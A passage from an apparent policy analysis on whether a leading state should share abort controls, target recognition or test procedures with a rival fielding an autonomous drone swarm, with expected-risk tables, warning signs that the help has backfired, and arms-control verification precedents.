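| Help | Chance of success | Chance of disaster if used | Laggard with enmity 0.6 | Laggard with enmity 0.8 | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
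| None | 5% | 10% | Holds back | Uses the swarm | 4% |
| Better target recognition | 9% | 6% | Uses the swarm | Uses the swarm | 6% |
| Partial abort control | 5% | 5% | Uses the swarm | Uses the swarm | 5% |
| Thorough abort control | 5% | 2% | Uses the swarm | Uses the swarm | 2% |

Any of the three kinds of help leads the milder laggard to use the swarm. Better target recognition and an abort control that prevents only half of the disasters therefore raise the expected risk. The thorough abort control prevents so many disasters that the expected risk falls, even though the laggard is now certain to use the swarm.

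Handing over target recognition would lower the expected risk only if the analysts were more than 60 per cent sure that the laggard would use the swarm even without help. The threshold is 50 per cent for the partial abort control and only 20 per cent for the thorough one. Handing over the thorough control would therefore lower the expected risk even if the analysts' estimate of 40 per cent were wrong by 10 or 15 points, which it easily could be.

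The leader should therefore offer the thorough abort control and withhold its target recognition. The control might send drones home if they lose contact with their operator or come within a set distance of an early-warning radar. If its engineers could build only the partial version, the leader would do better to wait, as advised earlier for small advances. The abort control also puts less pressure on the leader's own forces, because it leaves the laggard's chance of success at 5 per cent, while target recognition would nearly double it.

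The leader should share the design of the control and let the laggard build it, because a laggard would probably suspect a finished foreign device of containing a hidden off-switch, as Pakistan did. The control also has to leave the swarm nearly as effective as before. If it lowered the chance of success from 5 to 2 per cent, the more hostile laggard would do better to leave it switched off and accept the 10 per cent risk of disaster.

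Test procedures would be the better choice if the laggard's generals were overconfident. If they believed the chance of disaster was 6 per cent when it was really 10, the milder laggard would use the swarm without any help. Learning the true figure would persuade it not to, lowering its risk from 10 per cent to zero. But here the laggard has seen its drones attack the wrong targets and extended the trials, so there is no strong sign of overconfidence. The leader should probably offer the abort control first.

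### Signs of backfire

The leader needs a record of the situation before it helps, so that it can judge whether its help has made matters worse. In the drone case, its analysts should write down when they expect the swarm to enter service, how long the trials usually last and who has to approve an attack. They should do the same for the leader's own weapons, because the leader may also respond by taking more risk.

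| Sign | What analysts might see | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fielding | The swarm reaches a front-line unit six months ahead of schedule | A factory solved a production problem, or a crisis began |
| More authority for machines | An operator who used to approve each target now approves only an area | Jamming makes it hard to stay in contact with the drones |
| Shorter testing by the laggard | Trials last five months instead of twelve | The new method finds the same faults faster |
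| Shorter testing by the leader | Commanders ask to skip trials because the rival's weapon has improved | Budget cuts, or impatience that began before the transfer |

Shorter testing is easy to misread, because the sole purpose of the help may be to save time. Shorter testing is more worrying if the laggard also drops the hardest trials, such as those with jamming or civilian traffic. If the laggard both fields systems earlier and requires fewer human approvals, that would be stronger evidence that the help has backfired than either change alone.

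A transfer of authority to machines may be the hardest sign to detect. Satellites can show drones arriving at a base, but not whether the software waits for a person to approve each target. Analysts might learn more from exercises. For example, if the drones attack a few seconds after finding a target, probably no one has studied it first.

Rivals have sometimes let each other check such things within strict limits. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A leader could ask for similar access as a condition of its help. For example, its observers might attend an exercise and time the human approvals without seeing the software.

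The leader should also check that the laggard uses the method. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that the codes wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair is right, a military can defeat a lock without removing it, and a rival would find this very hard to discover from outside.

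A leader can't take knowledge back, so it makes sense to share it in stages where possible. In the drone case, it could share the rules for returning home after a loss of contact, watch the next round of exercises, and then decide whether to share the rest. But the first stage might provide only the partial abort control, which raises the expected risk. If the method works well only as a whole, the leader should agree on the checks first and then hand over everything at once.
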